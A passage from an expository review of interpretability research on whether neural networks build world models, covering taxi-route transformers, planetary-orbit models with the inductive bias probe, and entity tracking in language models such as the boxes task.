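Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model. They found each intersection's direction by a simpler method than regression. If c_v is the average of the activations over many visits to intersection v, and c̄ is the average over all intersections, the direction is

u_v = c_v − c̄.

The taxi's position was decoded by choosing the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18, this was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. A linear function of these averages also predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for a network with random weights.

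They then tested whether the model uses the position. Suppose the taxi is at X, one block west of its destination, so that it should drive east. Another intersection, T, is one block north of the destination, so a taxi there should drive south. At layer 11, they changed the activations x to

x′ = x + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X.

If the model uses its internal position, it should now choose south. In 200 such cases, it made the predicted move 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. In a larger set, the edit worked in more than half the cases for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections tested, and in at least one case for 99.3%.

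To test whether the model also represents streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction into the activations, gave the model a legal move, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In a second test, they fitted one linear probe per compass direction to predict where a move would lead. These probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of the fitting, compared with 0.03% when the labels were shuffled.

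This model updates a running estimate of its location from its recent positions, whereas the grid-walker transformers averaged all the moves so far. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the position information stored at earlier tokens cut decoding accuracy from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping it for only the last six moves restored accuracy to 91.7%.

Beckmann and colleagues also found what they call a goal compass, a plane in the model's activations in which the angle gives the direction to the destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi drove roughly that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Legal driving and finding the destination therefore depend on different parts of the representation.

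### Superposition

The model has to store 4,516 intersection directions in a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. They can't all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes interference between the features. The overlap here is greater than it has to be, since 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variance among the intersection directions. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48.1 degrees.

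A made-up example shows why this overlap is usually harmless but sometimes causes an error. The cosine of 48.1 degrees is 0.67, so if the model writes the true position with a strength of 500, the overlapping neighbour gets a reading of 500 × 0.67, or about 335, which is 165 lower. At a strength of 200, the neighbour gets 134, which is only 66 lower. If noise then raises the neighbour's reading by 100 relative to the true one, the stronger signal still gives the right intersection, but the weaker signal gives the wrong one.

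The directions for intersections with the same legal next moves tend to be similar, which limits the damage when the model confuses two intersections. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal next moves. For 91% of intersections, the closest group average was that of their own group, although each average includes the intersection being compared, which makes a match more likely for small groups. Othello models also tend to group states by legal next moves. If the model confuses two intersections where a taxi can go only north or east, its next move will still be legal, and it can then use the record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

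### Why unusual routes fail

The map was reconstructed from routes whose origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues generated routes like these, the taxi reached its destination for 81% of origin-destination pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. Positions where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves, though they made up only 5.4% of positions on these rides and 0.1% on ordinary rides. The signal for the taxi's true position is much weaker at these positions.

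They then divided the illegal moves into four main types. The last column shows what share of the probability of illegal moves disappeared when they removed the noise but kept the signal for the true position.

| Type | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Effect of removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction becomes the strongest | 80% |
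| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is strongest, but others still promote moves that are illegal there | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The true signal is so weak that an almost unrelated intersection takes over | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and the position signal is noisy | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6% occurred when sampling happened to pick a move that the model had given a very low probability. The edit requires the true position as an input, so the model couldn't make this correction by itself. But the result shows that the later layers mostly produce legal moves when the position signal is clean.

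The detour test leads to the same region, far from the destination late in the ride, because it repeatedly forces the least likely legal move, which almost always leads away from the destination. A single forced turn degraded the position signal no more than a turn the model chose, but with repeated detours, 25.6% of rides included an illegal move.

The compression test is the most important case because it seems to measure whether the model recognises when two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model's activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came later, during the continuations. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167.

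Continuation length doesn't fully explain this drop, although longer continuations contain more moves that could fail. The typical continuation was 83 moves long for destinations 31 to 45 moves away and 85 for those more than 60 moves away, yet the score fell from 0.700 to 0.167. The rate of illegal moves rose almost eightfold over the same range.

A high compression score can also be misleading, because a model can produce the same wrong continuations for both routes being compared. Early in the training of a smaller model, compression was 0.404 although only 1.8% of rides stayed on the streets.

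Finally, Beckmann and colleagues added the true position to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. Much of the gap remains, especially on the detour and compression tests. Either this edit is too weak to keep the position signal clean, or losing track of the position is not the only problem.

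The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a model has recovered a world model by the sequences it accepts, and the random-walk model fails by that definition. Their tests also show that the model makes illegal turns on long or unusual rides, which is a practical weakness whatever it has stored. But an illegal turn can come from a wrong map or from reading a correct map at the wrong place, and the output looks the same in both cases. Beckmann and colleagues show that most of this model's illegal turns come from reading a correct map at the wrong place. The model has an accurate map and uses it, but not reliably outside its training conditions.

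### Which routes and which objective

This defence does not apply to the models trained on shortest or noisy paths, from which Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively, by the same measure. Linear probes do much better on the shortest-path model, which fits the 91% in the earlier table. But in a direct comparison, the probe's directions worked less well than the averages for moving the taxi (20.5% against 35.5%), even though they decoded its position far more accurately. Both models did have a working representation of direction, but not a good map.

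The noisy-path and random-walk models have the same design. The noisy-path model processed more training tokens in total, 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it went through its data five times, so less training can't explain its poor map. The more likely cause is that its routes were less varied, though the random walks also supplied nearly three times as many distinct tokens. Shortest routes have no detours, so they contain little evidence about where a taxi can go after a wasteful but legal turn.

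The training objective matters too. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so next-token prediction does not force it to put everything it needs into its current activations. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a second task, in which a small network has to predict the next final-layer activations, hₜ₊₁, from the current ones, hₜ, and the next token, xₜ₊₁. They prove that if a model does both tasks perfectly, hₜ contains everything in the past that helps predict the future.

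They trained narrower models, with a stream 384 numbers wide, for six passes through the random walks instead of one. Under 75% random detours, 85% of routes were valid with next-token prediction alone, compared with 95% with the extra task. Compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the errors in the reconstructed map were few and mostly local. Using the original test code, Beckmann and colleagues measured a smaller difference in compression between the two models, 0.523 against 0.556. But on long rides, the activations of the model with the extra task gave a wrong intersection at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the other model.

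### The order of learning

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a model of this narrower design with next-token prediction and tested its checkpoints.

| Training steps | Intersections with all legal moves right | Compass error | Intersections decoded | Next intersection, probe | Rides that stay on the streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 87% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
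| 10,000 | 99% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

The model learned legal moves and the compass first, and precise positions later. Rides began to stay on the streets only as the positions became reliable. The grouping by legal moves was strongest at 10,000 steps, when 98% of intersections were closest to their own group's average. That share later fell to 89%. The model seems to have sorted intersections by their legal moves before it learned to tell apart the intersections in each group. This is a single training run, and the test that inserts an intersection's direction and follows a street from it got worse after 30,000 steps, while the probes for the same streets kept improving. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the insertion test became less suitable as the model came to rely on several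 past positions, because the test supplies only one.

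## Planetary orbits: does accurate prediction yield Newton's laws?

The tests on the taxi models made the original task harder. Another kind of test gives a trained network very few examples of a new task to see what sort of rule it adopts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and applied it to a model of planetary orbits. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the taxi study.

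They compare the model with Kepler and Newton. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict the planets' positions very accurately, but ellipses were little help with other kinds of motion. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network trained only to predict positions could do well by learning something like Kepler's ellipses, so accurate predictions don't show that it has learned anything like Newton's force.

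### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each training sequence lists the positions of these bodies at intervals of either a week or six months. Each coordinate runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

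The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

### The inductive bias probe

If a network has a model of some world, the rules it adopts from a few examples should depend only on the true state of that world. The inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

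1. Choose what counts as the state, such as the arrangement of discs on an Othello board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and use these to label 100 input sequences. Repeat this to make 100 different datasets.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on each dataset.
4. Run all 100 copies on the same held-out sequences and compare their predictions for pairs of sequences.

Accuracy would make little sense as a score here, because the labels of some states never appear in a dataset and nobody could work them out. The probe uses two other scores. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) for a fine-tuned copy's prediction. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

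R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)),

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Both are averages over the 100 copies. For a made-up example, take a walker who starts at position 1 on a short line and can step left, step right or stay. Four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

| Copy | "right, stay" (position 2) | "right, right, left" (position 2) | "right, right" (position 3) |
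|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sequences that end at position 2 get the same prediction from three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. The predictions differ in three of the eight comparisons between position 2 and position 3, so D-IB is 0.375. Even a learner that identified the positions correctly would get a D-IB of only about 0.5, because two positions receive the same random label half the time.

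Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Coin flips would produce an R-IB of 0.5. If that counts as 0, the scores in the example become 0.5 and 0.75. The two scores have to be read together, because a network that always gives the same answer gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one that answers at random gets 0 and 1.

Orbits need a different version of the test because their states, which consist of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, are continuous. Vafa and colleagues invented labels that were linear functions of the state and compared the orbit model with a learner that received the state directly. The orbit model should have made similar predictions for two orbits whenever that learner did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in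 similar states. The result was still poor when they pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and included two labelled points from every orbit in the fine-tuning data.

### Five laws of gravity

Force is a simple function of the state, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model to predict it. They started with the planets of our solar system, gave the model 1% of the true force vectors as labels, and found that it predicted the rest poorly. A very simple learner predicted the forces well when it was given the true states and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled points.

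They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 9,000 simulated systems. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so no model could infer that mass from positions alone. They therefore added two labelled points from each test system to the training data, which left distance as the only quantity that still varied. Finally, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions for five different samples of solar systems.

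| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Applied to a learner that received the true state, the same method found the correct law in every sample.

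The model did not extrapolate according to Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but the formulas may differ only because the predictions are inaccurate. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and the best-fitting one changes with the errors.

### Walkers on a line and Othello boards

The random-label version of the probe suits worlds with a finite number of states. Vafa and colleagues used it on walkers on a line (the "lattice") and on Othello. They tested five network designs: the transformer, two older recurrent networks (the RNN and the LSTM), and two newer designs that work similarly to those (Mamba and Mamba-2). As a control, they fine-tuned networks of the same design from random weights. In each cell, the first number is for this control and the second is for the pretrained network.

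| Design | Line with 5 positions, R-IB | Line with 5 positions, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 / 0.574 | 0.749 / 0.803 | 0.228 / 0.632 | 0.990 / 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 / 0.782 | 0.718 / 0.921 | 0.438 / 0.563 | 0.681 / 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 / 0.483 | 0.742 / 0.677 | 0.708 / 0.703 | 0.843 / 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 / 0.571 | 0.771 / 0.866 | 0.303 / 0.682 | 0.929 / 0.728 |
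| Mamba-2 | 0.244 / 0.617 | 0.785 / 0.864 | 0.468 / 0.653 | 0.896 / 0.694 |

Pretraining mostly helped on the line, although scores fell as the number of positions grew from two to five. On Othello, it lowered D-IB for every architecture. Some of those drops mean little. The untrained RNN's scores of 0.228 and 0.990, for example, are close to what random answers would get. The transformer's drop is harder to dismiss. After pretraining, its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, yet it was no better than an untrained network at treating equal boards alike (0.703 against 0.708) and worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843).

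This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose its moves. A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests a partial explanation. They fine-tuned the same designs on three meaningful questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom, and whether black is ahead along the edges. Pretraining helped every design on every question. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. So the pretrained network had learned something about the board that it could use on new tasks.

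The difference probably arises because the labels are random, so two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated values. A network that represents a board square by square will tend to make similar predictions for such boards, which lowers its D-IB even if its representation is accurate. The questions about counting discs suit such a representation. The probe is therefore a demanding test of whether a network treats each board as a separate state, and a low score doesn't mean that the network fails to represent the board. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores on the probe tended to do better on the three questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

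The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. With 10 labelled examples, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 and 0.363 on Othello. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. With more examples, the network distinguished more boards, and also more sequences that lead to the same board.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Pretrained networks may generalise by something coarser than the exact board. Vafa and colleagues suspected that this was the set of legal next moves, since that is all a network needs to predict random games. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, just as the three middle positions on a line of five all allow a step in either direction.

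To test this, they split the pairs of different states by whether both states had the same legal moves. On Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The difference was in the same direction for all five designs in both domains. In another test, they fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

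The taxi model's intersections showed a similar grouping. However, boards with the same legal moves probably also share many discs, so some of the gap may come from the boards' general similarity.

### Does fine-tuning erase what it is meant to measure?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the probe changes the network it is meant to examine. They replicated the orbit experiment and predicted force in 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. Predictions from a linear probe on the frozen network's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 0.05.

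Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had greatly changed the activations in the deeper layers, with a CKA below 0.2 between the original and fine-tuned networks, and had made a planet's speed and distance from the star harder to decode. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always the same. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making it seem that a network learned something in pretraining when fine-tuning taught it. In a simulated supernova, where the pretrained networks had predicted badly, a linear probe for energy was off by 140% on average, while a fully fine-tuned network was off by only 18%.

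This is good evidence that a failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove the information was missing beforehand, but it doesn't show that the orbit model uses force to predict positions. When the masses are fixed, force is a smooth function of position, and even random features can make such functions linearly decodable, so a network with random weights would be a stricter baseline than the raw inputs. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show that successful decoding doesn't guarantee correct prediction. They gave a simulated controller the exact state of a pole balanced on a cart but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the controller's performance fell.

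Narrow data also can't explain why the model failed the test on the strength of the force, because that test included stars with masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. Fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a pretrained model, so its failure here matters in practice even if the frozen network contained the right information.

### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The first problem is that the token for each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector. The network therefore has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits, including that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10.

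In the published orbit model, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the bins' positions only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances reliably, and therefore can't compute gravity. But they probed the vectors that enter the network, and acknowledge that it may store a better map nonlinearly. The model's predictions are so accurate that its later layers must recover positions much more precisely in some form.

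To find out when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points along sine waves, while varying the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33.

With 25,600 tokens, the formula gives 1 − R² ≈ 0.003 for 128 bins, a nearly perfect map, and 0.045 for 1,024 bins, about 16 times as much error. Reducing the error to the 128-bin level would take about 11 times as much data. Larger vocabularies need more data because each bin appears less often.

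For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, this formula predicts an error of less than one in a million, so it can't account for the 0.86 by itself. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of more data shrank sharply in larger runs of up to 100 million tokens, so the formula doesn't hold at that scale. Making the token vectors longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. Cutting the bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a great deal but made the positions coarser.

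### Training on noisy positions

The other solution is to use the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a model generating an orbit uses its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors build up until the planet flies off or falls into the sun. Bins limit this problem because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions.

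They reduced the build-up of errors by adding random noise to the input positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target:

L = Σᵢ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖².

Here, rᵢ is the planet's true position at step i, f is the network, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its strength. The network learns to predict well from slightly wrong positions, as it must when it generates an orbit. A moderate amount of noise (σ = 0.1) worked best. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of data tested. Without the noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had found.

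### Ellipses or forces

Even with continuous coordinates, whether the network represented force precisely depended on how many past positions it received as input. Liu and colleagues probed for the force on the planet and for the quantities that define its ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
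| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The change was gradual at lengths in between. A short calculation shows why two positions favour force. If the time step Δt is small, the next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + a Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, or force divided by mass. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), with Δt = 0.2 and an acceleration of 1 towards the star at (0, 0). The first two terms give (1.020, 0.199), which is where the planet would go in a straight line. The acceleration subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, so the prediction is (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The network can see both positions, so the acceleration is the only part it has to work out. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it.

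Fitting an ellipse is a valid way to predict an orbit. Networks with longer contexts made more accurate predictions, probably because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's if the training data contain only orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents force would do better in situations unlike its training data, but their evidence for the two kinds of representation comes from decoding.

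The success with two positions also depends on a simplified dataset in which every star has the same mass, so a planet's position alone determines its acceleration. In the original data the stars' masses varied, and a network would need at least three positions to estimate how strongly a star pulls. Shortening the context to two positions would therefore not solve the original problem.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether the training design affects results after fine-tuning. They kept the 7,000 bins and trained a transformer of almost the same size on 100,000 orbits. After fine-tuning with 25 force labels per orbit, the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions was 0.337, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.544 when the model used positions relative to the star and had an extra training task, predicting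 how its own activations for a planet would change by the next time step. These changes also raised the average cosine for orbits around a star twice as heavy, from 0.271 to 0.413. However, they pretrained each design only once, and a cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an error of 57 degrees.

### What this implies for broad text

None of these orbit models had read any text, but some commentary, such as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, connected the result to the language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors. The orbit model is more like Othello-GPT than like those language models, because it had ample data from one domain and only one task. Broad text contains Newton's law itself, along with explanations and worked problems that apply it to many things besides planets. In Park's experiments with cities, training on several tasks that depended on the same map made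 the networks' representations more alike. Text that uses the concept of force for many purposes might likewise favour a general representation of it, but neither the original orbit study nor Liu and colleagues' experiments tested this.

Some of these problems could also affect language models. They turn numbers into tokens whose vectors are initially unrelated, and Liu and colleagues think that any training with tokens may face the same difficulty. Language models also need long contexts, which favoured curve fitting in the orbit experiments. But a model that has learned physics from text has to recognise that what it learned about force applies to a list of coordinates, rather than discover force from the list.

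Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), putting the examples of forces in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Symbolic regression on the models' answers did not recover Newton's law for any of them. Textbooks state that law many times, so the likely problem is that the models did not apply it to these numbers. The result is therefore relevant to transfer but is weak evidence about what the models represent internally.

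Newer general models have found physical formulas from examples. According to a research roundup from February (Anthropic, 2026), physicists had calculated the behaviour of small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and obtained very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 then derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. The task began with algebra instead of raw measurements, and the models had undergone extensive post-training, so their success can't be credited to pretraining alone. But their success does show that the orbit model's failure is not a general limit on networks first trained to predict tokens.

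## Stories and instructions: keeping track of people and objects

Researchers use the term "entity tracking" for following where the people and objects in a text are, and what state they are in, as the text describes changes. A three-sentence story gives an example: "Ana puts the keys in the toolbox. Ben moves the toolbox to the shed. Ana takes the keys to the car." After the second sentence, the keys are in the shed, although that sentence doesn't mention them. After the third, the keys are in the car and the toolbox is still in the shed.

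Entity tracking lets researchers directly compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They can train the same network on a small world of beakers or boxes, with or without first pretraining it on broad text. The taxi and orbit models had no broad pretraining, so they don't allow this comparison.

### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early comparison in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using BART and T5, two language models pretrained on broad text. In both, half of the network (the encoder) reads the whole input at once, so its activations at an early word can reflect later sentences.

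The models were fine-tuned on two kinds of text. Alchemy lists the contents of seven beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player explores rooms, opens chests and picks things up. The models learned to predict the next instruction or game turn, without labels for the state of the world.

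To predict a beaker's final contents, Li and colleagues averaged the encoder's activations over the words that first described the beaker to get a vector h. They used the same encoder to turn each possible answer, such as "the first beaker has 4 brown", into a vector e. The probe is a matrix W, and its prediction is the answer with the highest e · Wh. A similar linear probe for TextWorld classified each fact as true, false or unknown.

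The table gives the percentage of beakers or objects that the probe got entirely right, and the percentage of whole TextWorld situations in which it made no mistakes. Where there are two numbers, the first is for BART and the second for T5. For networks without pretraining, the table gives the best result from either design.

| Network | Alchemy, beakers | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole situations |
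|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 / 75.5 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Pretrained only | 69.3 / 74.1 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No network, assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No network, guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues credit most of the result to pretraining. T5's score on beakers falls by only 1.4 points without fine-tuning, but without pretraining it is no better than assuming that nothing changed. However, Alchemy, the beaker dataset, has only 3,657 training examples, so the comparison shows only that a few thousand examples cannot replace pretraining. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from millions of games without any broad text, and a model trained on far more beaker stories might also have managed without pretraining.

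Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They used two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second drained. In the first text, they replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If the model uses this information, it should continue as if both beakers were empty and not suggest pouring from either. T5's next instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time after the edit, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. BART's rate rose to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%.

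### Most of the beakers were easy

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, objected that most of these cases require little tracking. In 62.7% of them, the beaker's contents had not changed. In another 24.9%, the beaker was empty at the end, which a probe can often predict from one instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases. In the remaining 12.4% of cases, it was right only 3.1% of the time.

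The hard cases add at most 0.124 × 3.1, or about 0.4 points, to the probe's score, so nearly all of the pretrained models' lead over the 62.7% baseline must come from emptied beakers. Pretraining seems to have helped the models connect an instruction with the right beaker, but there is little sign that they combined several changes. The edits don't answer the objection, because the only fact they transferred was that a beaker was empty. Kim and Schuster found similar problems in the other experiments.

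### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a harder task. A text gives the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations, such as "Put the bell into Box 4" or "Move the book into Box 2". The model has to complete a sentence like "Box 2 contains", and its answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. No single operation empties a box outright. As a baseline, they drew up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clause as the box.

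The models trained mainly on text failed. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Flan-T5, with up to 3 billion, mostly repeated the initial contents. One GPT-3.5 model beat the baseline and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. All three GPT-3.5 models did better than the GPT-3 models. One of the three had no training on human feedback, so Kim and Schuster suspected that the difference came from code in the pretraining data.

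Text pretraining alone did not prepare T5 for the boxes task, but T5 became almost perfect at it after fine-tuning. The same architecture trained on the task from random weights usually answered that the box was empty. Pretraining had therefore made the task learnable from the available examples. Pretraining on language had not helped with Othello, but the boxes task is written in English, so a pretrained model can reuse what it learned about words such as "put" and "into".

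T5 generalized only partly beyond its training data. After training on texts with at most two operations, it was right more than 45% of the time on longer ones. New object names reduced its accuracy only a little, but rewording the descriptions and operations, for example as "Take the furby out of Container A", reduced it substantially.

### Code in the pretraining data

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the explanation based on code by comparing open models with versions that had additional training on code. With 500 billion tokens of code, the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters clearly improved on boxes that at least one operation had changed, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained little. A DeepSeek model of that size did improve clearly, but its code version had 2 trillion tokens of code,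 so the benefit seems to depend on both model size and the amount of code. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.9% on changed boxes.

Code may help because predicting the next line of a program often requires knowing the current value of a variable that may have changed several times. But the code models also had more training, and Kim and colleagues had no models trained on an equal amount of additional ordinary text for comparison. Further training on mathematics helped much less. Code Llama with 34 billion parameters scored 45.5% on changed boxes, and a version trained further on mathematics scored 47.9%. The mathematical datasets were much smaller than the code datasets, which could partly explain why they helped less.

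### Strengthening a mechanism that already exists

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-7B that do a simpler version of the task, in which each box holds one object and the contents never change. A typical prompt begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends "Box F contains the". They found a set of attention heads that does this task in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning makes the same mechanism work better instead of building a new one.

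Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, describe how the mechanism works:

1. Where the text first mentions Box F, heads in early layers record the position of its object in the list.
2. Where the question mentions Box F, other heads look back to the first mention and collect that position.
3. At the last word of the prompt, a third group of heads receives the position.
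4. Heads in later layers look at the object in that position and copy its name into the answer.

The model passes along a position and copies the word "apple" only at the last step. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists 40 heads in Llama-7B that do this copying.

One of the models Prakash and colleagues studied had been fine-tuned on arithmetic, which improved its performance on the simple task. When Kim and colleagues gave it the full boxes task, its accuracy on changed boxes was 5.9%, compared with 4.3% for the base model, and neither did better than the random baseline. On unchanged boxes, its accuracy was 89.3%, down from the base model's 97.9%. Fine-tuning had strengthened the model's ability to look up what the text said about a box, which is of limited use once the contents change.

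### Natural stories and small models

The boxes task reads more like a program than a story, which may make models look worse than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Emma puts a wallet in a bag and then moves the wallet to a box. The model is correct if it gives a higher probability to a continuation in which she later takes the wallet out of the box than to one in which she takes it out of the bag. The hardest stories have four objects and four places.

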